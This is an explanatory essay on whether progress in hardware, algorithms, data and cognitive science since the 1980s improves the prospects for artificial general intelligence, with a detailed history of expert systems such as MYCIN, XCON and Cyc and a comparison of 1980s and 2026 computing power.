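# Whether advances in hardware, computer science and cognitive science since the 1980s improve the prospects for artificial general intelligence

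## The argument from better tools, and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can learn and do roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can. Narrow AI means a system built for one task or domain that cannot carry its skill to others, such as a chess program that beats every human player but cannot play draughts. AI's founders in the 1950s wanted to build the general kind, but the problem proved much harder than they expected. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a guide to the field that he has updated since, Wang (2007) recounts that mainstream researchers turned to domain-specific problems and special-purpose solutions during the 1970s and 1980s.

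The best-known product of that turn was the expert system, a program that draws conclusions in one domain from rules that its builders learned from human experts and wrote in by hand. Expert systems dominated AI in the 1980s, but the commercial boom around them collapsed without producing general AI. Soon after 2000, a few researchers proposed returning to the founders' goal. They argued that they could expect to do better because they had better tools: faster computers, better algorithms, and more knowledge of how minds and brains work.

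Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the history of AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016), concluded that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercially useful expert systems rather than human-level AI. Most people who built expert systems were not trying to build AGI, which limits the comparison with the 1980s.

### AGI and the systems of 2026

Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, date the term AGI to 2002, when Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss chose it as the title of a book they were contributing to. They wanted a term for what "artificial intelligence" had originally meant, because that name had come to refer to narrow work. Wang acknowledges that someone may have used the phrase earlier. The book appeared in 2006, and about forty researchers attended a workshop on AGI that year. A conference followed in 2008 and a journal in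 2009.

Those researchers never agreed on how general an AGI must be. Wang and Goertzel, in the *Introduction* to a 2012 volume on the field's foundations, describe intelligence as a general-purpose capability that includes generalizing to fundamentally new areas. Wang distinguishes several readings of this generality. On one, an AGI can solve every problem that humans can solve. On another, it can solve every problem that any computer could solve. This second reading is mathematically precise, but AIXI, the model that best fits it, is uncomputable, so no machine could run it, however fast. Wang's own project, NARS, uses a looser reading, on which an AGI can *try* any problem it is able to represent, but may do badly. Wang knows of no research project that proposed an AGI able to solve every problem whatsoever, though critics sometimes assume that AGI requires this. The human-based reading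 is the most common, and the definition at the top of this section is close to it. Some in the field object to this reading because it uses people as the standard.

The AI systems now at the centre of the debate work differently from expert systems. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number called a weight. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on their connections, adds the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. Developers set the weights by training the network rather than writing them in. The network produces an output for an example, and the training program measures how far that output is from the right one, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. A large language model is a neural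 network that developers train in this way to predict what comes next in vast amounts of text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems.

All this takes arithmetic, which is usually counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. In the simplest kind of network, each weight requires about two FLOP per input, one multiplication and one addition, so a network with a billion weights needs about two billion FLOP per input. Training takes several times as many FLOP per example, because the program must also calculate how to change every weight. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of FLOP a computer performs each second. A slow computer can perform as many FLOP as a fast one if it runs for longer, so one change since the 1980s is that the same computation takes less time.

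As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use AI, and the leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. Whether this amounts to AGI depends largely on what "general" means. Some researchers argue that AGI is already here, but Wang considers any such announcement a personal opinion as long as the field has no agreed measure.

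### How its advocates put the argument

Goertzel, one of the three people who coined the term "artificial general intelligence", put the argument most compactly in the abstract of a talk, *Does the Future of AGI Lie in Cognitive Synergy?* He wrote that researchers had returned to the original goals of AI because advances in computer hardware, computer science, cognitive psychology, neuroscience and domain-specific AI had put them in "a far better position" than the field's founders. Engineers, he argued, could now build distributed, real-time systems with large memories and many processors. AI research had produced ingenious algorithms and data structures that worked in practice, and cognitive science and neuroscience had taught designers a good deal about how a human-like mind would have to be organized overall.

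He measures progress from the 1950s to the 2000s, which makes it easier to show an improvement. Some of that progress had already happened by the time of the expert systems, and it did not prevent their failure. Only progress made after 1985 bears on whether designers now have better prospects than designers did in 1985.

In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, Goertzel (2007) responded to a dispute over the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts and asked whether the renewed optimism about AI was another temporary wave of enthusiasm or the start of a period of rapid growth. Schmidhuber (2007) was less guarded in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*. He stressed "ongoing dramatic hardware speedups" and said that AI theory had at last become a formal science, with proofs about what the best possible agent would do in an unknown environment.

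The Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the argument for a different purpose: to persuade people to take the dangers of advanced AI seriously. The obvious objection was that AI researchers had been promising human-level machines since 1956 and had not delivered. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) answered that past underestimates of the difficulty do not guarantee that AI will never succeed. They listed advantages "that past researchers lacked", namely better AI and machine learning algorithms, rising research spending by technology companies, hardware that made it feasible to run algorithms that need a lot of computation, enormous datasets, and insights from neuroscience. They concluded that nobody could be confident human-level AI would arrive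 in the next few decades, since nobody knew how to build it, but that it seemed best to allow for the possibility.

This list includes data and corporate money, which Goertzel's does not. He did count domain-specific AI as an advance, because he thought decades of narrow work had produced parts that a general system could use. Voss and Jovanović take nearly the opposite view. They describe a "Narrow AI Trap", in which pressure for quick results leads programmers to solve a particular task with their own intelligence, so the system has the solution but not the ability to find one. Goertzel and Voss, two of the people who named the field, thus came to disagree about whether a large part of AI's progress since the 1980s was progress towards AGI.

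Two years after the Singularity Institute's paper, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the same institute, published a longer treatment in a chapter entitled *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They set out what might hasten the arrival of human-level AI and what might delay it. Their "accelerators" were these:

- more hardware
- better algorithms
- massive datasets
- progress in psychology and neuroscience
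- accelerated science, as more researchers work with better means of sharing results
- economic incentive
- first-mover incentives, the wish of companies and states to get there before a rival

Against these they set four "speed bumps":

- an end to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip
- depletion of low-hanging fruit, since researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first
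- societal collapse
- disinclination, a decision by people to hold back from building such systems

The chapter is more balanced than the earlier statements because readers can at least compare the two lists. It is not independent support for the 2010 paper, however, because Salamon co-wrote both. Of the four speed bumps, only the depletion of low-hanging fruit concerns the difficulty of the ideas. The other three are events that might affect the chip industry, society or people's willingness to continue.

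### The premises

Put as a chain of claims, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Certain lacks held back the AI of the 1980s: computers were slow, algorithms were weak, and there was too little data, money and knowledge of how minds work.
2. Later advances have greatly reduced those lacks.
3. Reducing them raises the chance that an attempt to build AGI will succeed.
4. Nothing else of equal weight still blocks the way.

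The argument's two conclusions are that designers of AGI have better prospects now than their predecessors had in 1985, and that these prospects are good. The first conclusion follows from the first three premises, but the second also needs the fourth.

When success requires several things together, removing one obstacle can improve the odds enormously and still leave them poor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI requires both adequate hardware and a correct design, and that in 1985 the chance of having the hardware was 1 in 100 and the chance of finding the design, given the hardware, was also 1 in 100. The chance of success was then 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If adequate hardware became certain, the chance of success would rise a hundredfold to 1 in 100, and failure would still be overwhelmingly likely.

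The calculation also treats the chance of finding a design as fixed. Better hardware may well raise it, which would strengthen the optimists' case. A researcher with a fast computer can try more designs in a year and can use crude methods that would be hopeless on a slow one. Yudkowsky and colleagues had this in mind when they gave the merit of new hardware as making algorithms that need a lot of computation feasible. If the effect is strong, hardware and design are partly substitutes, and better hardware makes the design problem easier.

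On the fourth premise, none of the advocates thought that better tools were enough. Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem" needing new insight. Goertzel thought that so much progress had not yet produced human-like intelligence because a main ingredient, which he called cognitive synergy, was still missing. He argued that the parts of a mind have to fit together so closely that each helps the others, as the organs of a body do, but AI researchers had developed their algorithms in separate communities, on separate principles, for separate tasks. He believed that the technology of the day would be enough once somebody integrated the parts properly.

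### Three meanings of "prospects"

People who disagree about whether the prospects for AGI have improved may be answering different questions: whether AGI is possible at all, how soon it will come, or whether a particular team's design will work. Better tools affect the answer to each question differently.

Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. On their account, human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that would let them run on a computer. If they are right, faster computers bring AGI no closer. Their argument assumes that a machine would have to model the human system in order to equal it, which someone who thinks intelligence can come about in more than one way will reject. But it does show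 that advocates of the argument from better tools assume that AGI is possible and that the obstacles are practical.

The argument is strongest on timing, because if AGI is possible, faster computers and better algorithms can plausibly bring it about sooner. How much sooner is a separate question. An advance that moved AGI from 2200 to 2100 would improve its prospects but be of no use to a designer working in 2010. Goertzel (2007), in a talk disputing some of Kurzweil's predictions, remarked that it is a lot easier to predict what will happen than when, and pointed out that even Microsoft could not tell how long the next version of Windows would take.

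A claim about a particular design is the boldest of the three, and AGI enthusiasts have often made it. In *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), Voss wrote that "given the right design" the hardware and software of the day were already adequate. Someone who believes this has little reason to care about further progress in computing, since only the design is missing. By 2023 AGI had still not arrived on his plan, and Voss and Jovanović attributed the delay to the lack of any project with both the right theory and enough money. They also judged it extremely unlikely that large language models would become AGI with minor enhancements, because such models do not keep learning in real time and, in their view, lack robust reasoning.

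The value of an advance also depends on the design. Wang distinguishes projects by what they try to reproduce. Some copy the structure of the brain, and a better map of its neurons is very useful to them. Others, such as ChatGPT in his example, aim at human-like behaviour. A huge stock of human writing helps them in a way that it would not help a team working from a mathematical principle of rational choice. The road-maps for these goals overlap only in part. Better tools could therefore have improved the prospects of AGI without helping the designs of the people who first made the argument.

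## How expert systems worked and why they stalled

The argument that better tools improve the prospects for artificial general intelligence starts from the claim that slow computers, weak algorithms and a shortage of data and of knowledge about minds held AI back in the 1980s. Expert systems are a good test of this claim because their builders left detailed accounts of what went wrong. If slow machines caused the trouble, later hardware should have fixed it, but faster hardware alone would have done little if the cause was the way people put knowledge into the programs.

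### Rules, facts and an engine

By the 1970s many AI researchers had stopped looking for a single powerful method of reasoning. General-purpose programs searched through possible sequences of actions, and all but toy problems had so many that the computer ran out of time and memory before it reached a reasonable decision. The emphasis then moved from reasoning to knowledge, according to the historian of computing Thomas Haigh in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column for *Communications of the ACM*. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford concentrated on what human experts know. Its DENDRAL program worked out the structure of chemical compounds, and a successor, MYCIN, advised doctors on which bacterium was probably causing an infection and which drugs to give.

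An expert system of this kind has a rule base, a working memory and an inference engine. The rule base holds the experts' knowledge as statements of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". The working memory holds the facts of the current case. In MYCIN, each fact consists of an attribute, an object and a value, such as *stain, organism 1, gram-negative*, plus a number for how certain it is. The inference engine is the program that applies the rules to the facts. MYCIN's engine contained no medical knowledge, so the Stanford group could remove the rules, keep the engine under the name EMYCIN and load it with rules from another field. Companies later sold engines without rules as "shells".

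An engine can use its rules in either direction. In forward chaining, it starts from the facts. On each cycle it finds the rules whose conditions match the working memory, picks one and applies it. This changes the working memory, so different rules match on the next cycle. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a goal, such as the identity of the organism, and looks for rules whose conclusions bear on it. Each condition of such a rule then becomes a goal. The engine checks the working memory for the answer, then looks for a rule that could supply it, and prompts the user if there is none. University of Texas at Austin's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* gives the procedure in a few lines of pseudocode. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, and its builders, in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, sometimes called it an evidence-gathering program because it had so many pieces of data to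 inquire about.

### Three rules at work

The doctors who worked on MYCIN usually told the programmers that one finding "suggests" another, not that it proves it, so most of the rules carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives an English translation of one rule, which applies to an organism whose identity is still uncertain. If the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a factor of 0.8, that it belongs to the class Enterobacteriaceae. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

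Here are three simpler rules in the same style, with invented medicine and invented numbers:

- Rule 1: if the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped, conclude that it belongs to family E (0.6).
- Rule 2: if the infection followed abdominal surgery, conclude that the organism belongs to family E (0.5).
- Rule 3: if the organism belongs to family E, conclude that drug D is suitable (0.9).

Suppose the goal is to find out whether drug D is suitable. Only Rule 3 reaches a conclusion about that, and it requires the organism to belong to family E, so the new goal is to find out whether it does. Rules 1 and 2 are both relevant to that goal. No rule supplies the stain, the shape or the patient's surgical history, so the program prints questions about them. The doctor answers that the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped and that the patient has had surgery.

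Rule 1 now gives family E a certainty of 0.6, and Rule 2 gives it 0.5. To combine two positive factors *a* and *b*, MYCIN computes *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), which here is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Rule 1 leaves a gap of 0.4 to full certainty, and Rule 2 closes half of it. The order makes no difference, because 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.8. Rule 3 then multiplies the result by 0.9, so MYCIN concludes that drug D is suitable with a certainty of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

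Doubtful facts weaken a conclusion because the engine multiplies a rule's factor by the certainty of its least certain condition. If the doctor is only 0.7 sure of the stain, Rule 1 contributes 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the certainty of family E falls to about 0.71. A forward-chaining engine would reach the same conclusions from the same facts, but it would need them at the start and would not choose which questions to ask.

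### R1 at Digital Equipment

XCON, the most famous commercial expert system, used forward chaining. It checked orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC)'s VAX computers and laid out the components. Customers could choose from about 400 kinds of component, so most orders were one of a kind and many lacked a necessary part. DEC's own attempts to write such a program had all failed. In *The Formative Years* (1981), John McDermott recounts building it from if-then rules at Carnegie Mellon University. He named it R1, and DEC later renamed it.

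The prototype took about three months of one person's work and had 250 rules. By September 1979 it had 750. DEC then tested R1 on its 50 most recent orders, with six experts checking the output. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix and most of them in details finer than human configurers normally worked out. DEC put the program into regular use in January 1980. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, R1 had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and DEC estimated that it saved $25 million a year. Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) quotes a textbook passage that gives $40 million for R1 alone, whereas Haigh says DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million with XCON and a related system together.

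R1 worked partly because McDermott had a suitable problem. Configuring a typical order took about a thousand steps with about three options at each, which could have required an enormous search. But someone with enough knowledge could place the components in a sequence that never required backtracking, so R1 needed hardly any search. McDermott nearly started with DEC's PDP-11 computers instead, which had over ten times as many components and vaguer constraints. He thought that if he had, DEC would never have adopted R1.

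Other firms followed. According to the Computer Museum's *Expert Systems Wall* (1985), industry was using several hundred expert systems, for jobs from canning soup to planning space missions. So the technology was useful, at least for a while, but it did not grow into anything broader.

### What went wrong

Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026) compares the expert-systems boom with the current boom in large language models, and lists the limitations that led people to dismiss expert systems as a failed technology. Most of these limitations are visible even in the successful systems, MYCIN and R1.

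Getting knowledge out of experts was slow, a problem that became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. When McDermott finished his prototype, he guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. It had a third, and special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task. Much of this knowledge came to light only when an expert saw R1 make a mistake, so McDermott could not have collected it all in advance by interview. DEC also had no single source for the eight to ten pieces of information that R1 needed about each component, and compiling them took another three months. Firms that sold empty shells ran into the same problem. As Senator explains, most of the cost of an expert system lay in acquiring and representing the knowledge, and a shell came without any.

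Expert systems were also brittle, failing abruptly on cases their builders had not foreseen. MYCIN described a case with 65 clinical parameters. Shortliffe noted that these would describe a patient's condition completely only if they included everything clinically relevant, which he called "a dubious assumption at present". If a patient had an unusual feature that none of the parameters could express, MYCIN could neither take it into account nor detect that anything was missing. A doctor would at least notice that the case was strange.

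Expert systems lacked common sense, and their rules left out the background knowledge that explained them. One MYCIN rule excludes five named antibiotics when the patient has meningitis, but it doesn't include the reason, so the program could not work out when that reason might not apply. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981) argues more generally that such rules are a compressed form of underlying models of disease, and that only this deeper knowledge can justify them. MYCIN had an explanation feature, but according to *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, its explanations consisted entirely of rules and goals. A doctor who typed WHY got the rule the program was working on, but not the medical reason for it.

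These programs also could not learn from experience. According to Middlesex University's figures, XCON had got between 1,600 and 4,000 orders wrong by 1986, and a person had to use those errors to improve its rules. By 1987 the main American AI conference grouped its papers on machine learning with those on knowledge acquisition, which Senator takes as a sign that people saw the need to supplement knowledge entered by hand. Neural networks, one family of learning programs, had little part in this because the mainstream of the field had dropped them.

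MYCIN handled uncertainty poorly. Its combining formula treated every rule as independent evidence, so ten rules with a certainty factor of 0.2 each would bring a conclusion to 0.89, even if all ten restated the same fact. Negative evidence could also have too much effect. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, from the same book on MYCIN, describes a case in which eight or nine rules brought a hypothesis to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of strength 0.8 then cut it to 0.199, just under the 0.2 threshold below which MYCIN disregarded a belief. After the group changed the formula in about 1977, the same evidence gave 0.99. Many certainty factors also mixed up how likely something was with how much it mattered. The rule for burned patients, for example, gave extra weight to the bacterium *Pseudomonas* because infections with it are often fatal.

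This may not have hurt MYCIN much. Its builders considered its decisions excellent in spite of the theory. One of their critics, Barclay Adams, explained that MYCIN could do well because it chose drugs to cover a group of likely organisms and did not have to pick the single most likely one. He warned that the method might do worse in other fields. In a January 1976 memo, Shortliffe described five alternative schemes, including one that used the prior probability of each hypothesis. The group never adopted that scheme, partly for lack of time but largely because MYCIN was doing well without it. Other builders then used the original method in fields where it had not been tested, and according to *The Certainty-Factor Model* it became the standard approach in rule-based systems.

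Expert systems were expensive to maintain. Polit, who describes DEC's experience from the inside in *R1 And Beyond* (1984), judges that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and considerable help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could look after XCON themselves. The company then set up a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship to train more people. In 1979, while R1 was growing to 750 rules, McDermott had found it straightforward to add knowledge once he had extracted it from the experts. XCON had grown to 2,500 rules by the time Polit wrote. Soloway and colleagues, in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), put it at 6,200, about half of which changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily in 1987, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new language. DEC had 59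 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems by 1989, Haigh reports. Few other companies could afford anything like that, and many found that using expert systems required them to hire a new kind of expert.

Some of the causes had nothing to do with AI. Phillips's thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, *If It Works, It's Not AI* (1999), blames inexperienced managers, confusion between selling products and selling consultancy, and programs that did not fit in with customers' other systems. Senator adds that the task an expert system automated was often a small part of a professional's job. Doctors do not spend most of their time on diagnosis, so a program that diagnosed well saved them little time, and no advance in computing or psychology would have changed that.

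### Cyc, or common sense by hand

The most ambitious response to brittleness was Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense. Doug Lenat started the project in the mid-1980s at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), an American industrial consortium. An ordinary expert system covers one narrow field, but Cyc was meant to contain both the facts in an encyclopedia and the everyday knowledge that encyclopedia writers assume readers already have. Lenat estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years, after which he expected Cyc to contain enough knowledge to learn the rest from books and newspapers.

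That point never came. In 1994 MCC handed the project to a private company, which still develops and licenses Cyc, now with some 30 million rules. Haigh argues that the larger vision failed partly because it is impossible to build a single consistent knowledge base, since what is true in one setting is often false in another, and more rules create more conflicts that someone has to resolve. Senator views Cyc more favorably, counting it among the benefits of the period because it set out common-sense knowledge in a form that other systems could use.

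Cyc poses a problem for the argument from better tools. It has nearly five thousand times as many rules as XCON had in 1987, and its failure suggests that a shortage of knowledge was not the only problem in the 1980s. But Lenat's staff could enter only what they could put into formal rules, which may be a small part of what people know. Cyc's failure is therefore much stronger evidence against writing knowledge in by hand than against giving systems more of it.

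### Faster machines, and a warning

Hardware did limit some of the AI of the 1980s. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) distinguished ordinary expert systems, which mostly used prewritten tactics, from "high-road" systems, which reasoned in small steps from first principles. The high-road approach was one way around the problem of systems having rules without the reasons behind them, but it was too slow for most large applications on the computers of the day, and only researchers used it.

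Lisp, the language of most AI research, had a reputation for being slow. Two companies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it quickly and excellent tools for programmers. General-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo soon overtook these machines. Sun and Apollo sold far more workstations, so they could spread the cost of each new design more widely. Phillips lists the steady improvement of ordinary chips among the reasons the specialized hardware firms failed. Expert-system shells moved to general-purpose workstations and then to personal computers.

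Within a few years, expert systems could run on cheaper and faster machines than their designers had started with, but they remained brittle and expensive to maintain. This was close to a natural experiment on whether better hardware would fix those problems. Rule processing ended up as a feature of Oracle and other database products.

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned to persuade Americans that the project threatened their lead in computing, and Britain and the United States started their own programmes. The Japanese project fell well short of its goals. The writers Phillips reviews blame inflated expectations, the difficulty of setting up a new kind of research institute in Japan and a lack of enthusiasm among researchers.

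The American programme is more instructive. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. According to Haigh, the plan assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved, and DARPA also funded work on better hardware. Speech recognition made good progress, but the flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle, did not, and DARPA abandoned it at the end of 1987. Research at Carnegie Mellon under the programme still became a foundation for later self-driving vehicles. The episode shows that people spent heavily on the assumption and were disappointed, but it does not refute the assumption for every kind of AI, because budget cuts contributed to the retreat and four years was a short time for hardware to improve.

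Some researchers had seen the trouble coming. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence on whether expectations had risen too high. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which, within five years, Strategic Computing collapsed, the Fifth Generation made no progress, every start-up failed and the money disappeared. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter", but he did not think it very likely. John McDermott, R1's author, doubted that disappointed customers would turn away from AI. When someone in the audience asked for examples of successful expert systems besides R1, he named several but admitted that he did not know how far their owners used them or how much money they saved.

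Another panellist, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University, complained that people looked at a few working systems and concluded that more rules and faster machines would solve the remaining problems. He said the field had only weak theories of knowledge and weaker ones of how to use it. By the end of the decade the AI winter had arrived, much as Drew McDermott had described it.

### What would have cured each fault

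Chandrasekaran's diagnosis suggests that expert systems needed a better understanding of minds, whereas the advocates of Strategic Computing had relied on better hardware. The table below rates how much each advance would have helped with each fault. "Main" means the advance addresses the cause of the fault, "helps" means it would have eased the fault or supported another remedy, and "little" means it would have left the fault much as it was.

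These are judgements about what might have happened, some firmer than others. XCON already ran satisfactorily when its upkeep became a problem, so a faster computer would have changed little. The column on minds is the most speculative, because it depends on theories that nobody had. Faster machines are not the main cure for any of the six faults, but they matter more than that suggests, because a program that learns from many examples has to do far more arithmetic than one that applies rules people have written.

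| Fault | Faster machines | Better algorithms | More data | Better understanding of minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge acquisition | Helps: learning from examples takes computation | Main: programs that learn, in place of interviews | Main: examples or text to learn from | Helps: better ways to draw out what experts know |
| Brittleness | Helps: makes reasoning from first principles affordable | Main: methods that generalize to unforeseen cases | Main: wider coverage of unusual cases | Helps: clues to how people cope with novelty |
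| Lack of common sense | Helps: allows larger stores of knowledge and longer reasoning | Main: a way to acquire everyday knowledge without writing it in | Main: a record of everyday knowledge far larger than people could enter | Main, if anyone had found a workable theory of everyday knowledge |
| Inability to learn | Helps: makes repeated training practical | Main: a method for correcting the program from its errors | Helps: supplies the experience, but only to a program that can learn | Helps: suggests how learning might work |
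| Weak handling of uncertainty | Helps: allows fuller probability calculations | Main: sounder rules for combining evidence, some of them known by 1976 | Helps: measured frequencies in place of experts' guesses | Little |
| Cost of upkeep | Little: the difficulty lay in changing rules, not running them | Main: retraining in place of editing, or better-organized rules | Helps: fresh examples for retraining | Little |

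## How much computing power has grown since the 1980s

No computer of the 1980s could do enough arithmetic to train anything like a modern language model. One AI chip now does about half a million times as many operations per second as a Cray-2, the leading supercomputer of 1985. The largest data centre has the computing capacity of more than a million such chips.

### Machines of the 1980s and of 2026

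Symbolics (1985) advertised that its 3600 family of Lisp machines carried out most simple instructions in 180 to 250 nanoseconds, or roughly five million a second. In July 1986 the company announced a mid-range model with 4 megabytes of memory, priced at $65,900, according to the Computer History Museum's *Symbolics 3650*.

The Cray-2 was a shared machine for government laboratories and large universities. *Advanced Architecture Computers* (Dongarra and Duff, 1989) lists a peak speed of 1.95 billion FLOP/s across four processors and a price of $15 million to $20 million. Cray Research's brochure lists a memory of 256 million 64-bit numbers, or about 2 gigabytes.

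Thinking Machines took another approach with the Connection Machine. It had up to 65,536 very simple processors, which all performed the same operation at once on different data, according to the company's *Connection Machine Model CM-2 Technical Summary* (1987). The University at Buffalo's *The Connection Machine CM-2* gives the machine's theoretical peak as 32 billion FLOP/s, while other descriptions give 2.5 billion. The lower figure can't be the maximum, because one team reached 6 billion in 1989.

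*Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known AI data centre, with capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts still use as a unit of computing power, although newer chips are faster. Epoch AI's data put the price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025 and imply a speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers.

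| Machine | Year | Peak speed | Memory | Price at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics 3650 | 1986 | about 5 million simple instructions/s | 4 MB | $65,900 |
| Cray-2 | 1985 | 1.95 billion FLOP/s (64-bit) | 2 GB | $15–20 million |
| Connection Machine CM-2 | 1987 | up to 32 billion FLOP/s (32-bit) | 0.5 GB or more | — |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 10^15 FLOP/s (16-bit) | 80 GB | $26,000 (2025) |
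| Colossus 2 | 2026 | 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s (16-bit) | roughly 100 million GB | roughly $17 billion, chips only |

The last two entries for Colossus 2 are crude estimates. The memory figure is based on 80 gigabytes per H100-equivalent, and the price is what the same capacity would cost in GB300s, a newer Nvidia chip with 2.3 times the speed per dollar of an H100.

### A modern training run on a Cray-2

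Training one of the largest language models of 2023 took on the order of 10^25 FLOP. A Cray-2 running at 1.9 billion FLOP/s would need roughly 170 million years to do this. The figure is 162 million years at the exact peak speed that Dongarra and Duff list, and 186 million at the 1.7 billion FLOP/s they report for a program that multiplied matrices, the main operation in a neural network.

Even that assumes a far higher efficiency than neural networks achieved on the Cray-2. Blelloch and Rosenberg's *Network learning on the connection machine* reports training networks on the first Connection Machine at nearly twice the speed of a Cray-2. *Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed* (Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues, 1988) says their program could handle 13 million connections a second on a full-sized Connection Machine, so the Cray-2 must have handled about 7 million. Training takes about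 six FLOP per connection for each example. The Cray-2 was therefore doing about 40 million useful FLOP/s, or 2 per cent of its peak, and at that rate the run would take more than seven billion years. The network wouldn't have fitted in the machine either, because 100 billion weights is nearly 400 times as many numbers as the Cray-2 could hold.

A single H100 running at peak speed would take about 320 years. Colossus 2 would take less than two hours at peak speed, or several hours in practice, since real training runs fall well short of the peak.

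### Where the speed came from

Until the mid-2000s, most of the improvement came from shrinking transistors. Chipmakers could fit more of them on a chip. Each transistor also switched faster and used less power, so chipmakers could raise the clock speed without the chip overheating, an effect called Dennard scaling. According to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), Moore's law and Dennard scaling together made microprocessors about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010. Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s. Transistors kept shrinking, but their power use no longer fell in proportion, and clock speeds stalled at a few billion cycles per second.

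Chipmakers responded by designing chips that do more work on each tick. The Cray-2 ran at 244 million ticks a second and did eight FLOP per tick. An H100's clock is only seven or eight times as fast, but the chip does over half a million FLOP per tick. Nearly all of its advantage over the Cray-2 comes from doing many operations at once.

Part of the growth also comes from less exact arithmetic. A circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers is much smaller than one for 64-bit numbers, so more of them fit on a chip, and each number takes a quarter of the memory. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision because training consists of many small, approximate corrections. An H100 reaches at most about 67 trillion FLOP/s on 64-bit numbers, which makes it 34,000 times as fast as a Cray-2, compared with 500,000 times as fast on 16-bit numbers. Weather forecasters who needed the extra precision would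 therefore have gained much less than AI developers did.

Rahman finds in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the speed of AI hardware on 16-bit numbers has grown by 36 per cent a year. He credits denser chips and designs specialized for AI. Number formats with fewer bits, and circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one step, added further gains.

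Memory bandwidth grew much less than arithmetic speed. The Cray-2 could move a billion numbers, or 8 gigabytes, to and from memory each second. An H100 moves about 3,350 gigabytes a second, about 400 times as much. Faster links between chips also mattered, because a large training run has to spread one network over thousands of chips. Blelloch and Rosenberg found in the 1980s that communication between processors, rather than processor speed, was the main obstacle to faster training.

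### Cheaper computing and bigger budgets

Developers can get more computing by spending more or because each dollar buys more. Price-performance measures how much computing speed an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. In 2025 dollars, a Cray-2 supplied about 43 FLOP/s per dollar, while an H100 supplies about 38 billion and a GB300 about 90 billion. Price-performance has therefore risen roughly two-billion-fold since 1989, or about 80 per cent a year. These figures somewhat overstate the growth, because they count 64-bit and 16-bit operations as equal and because Cray-2 buyers paid a premium for the fastest machine available.

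Growth has been slower lately. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Performance per dollar hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. These figures use the peak speeds on specification sheets and the price of the chip alone. Similar figures in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also leave out electricity, cooling and buildings.

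Spending on training has grown much faster than compute per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training the leading language models rises 3.5-fold a year and the compute used to train them rises fivefold. This is consistent with compute per dollar growing 1.49-fold a year, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. On a logarithmic scale, used because the two factors multiply, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the recent growth in training compute.

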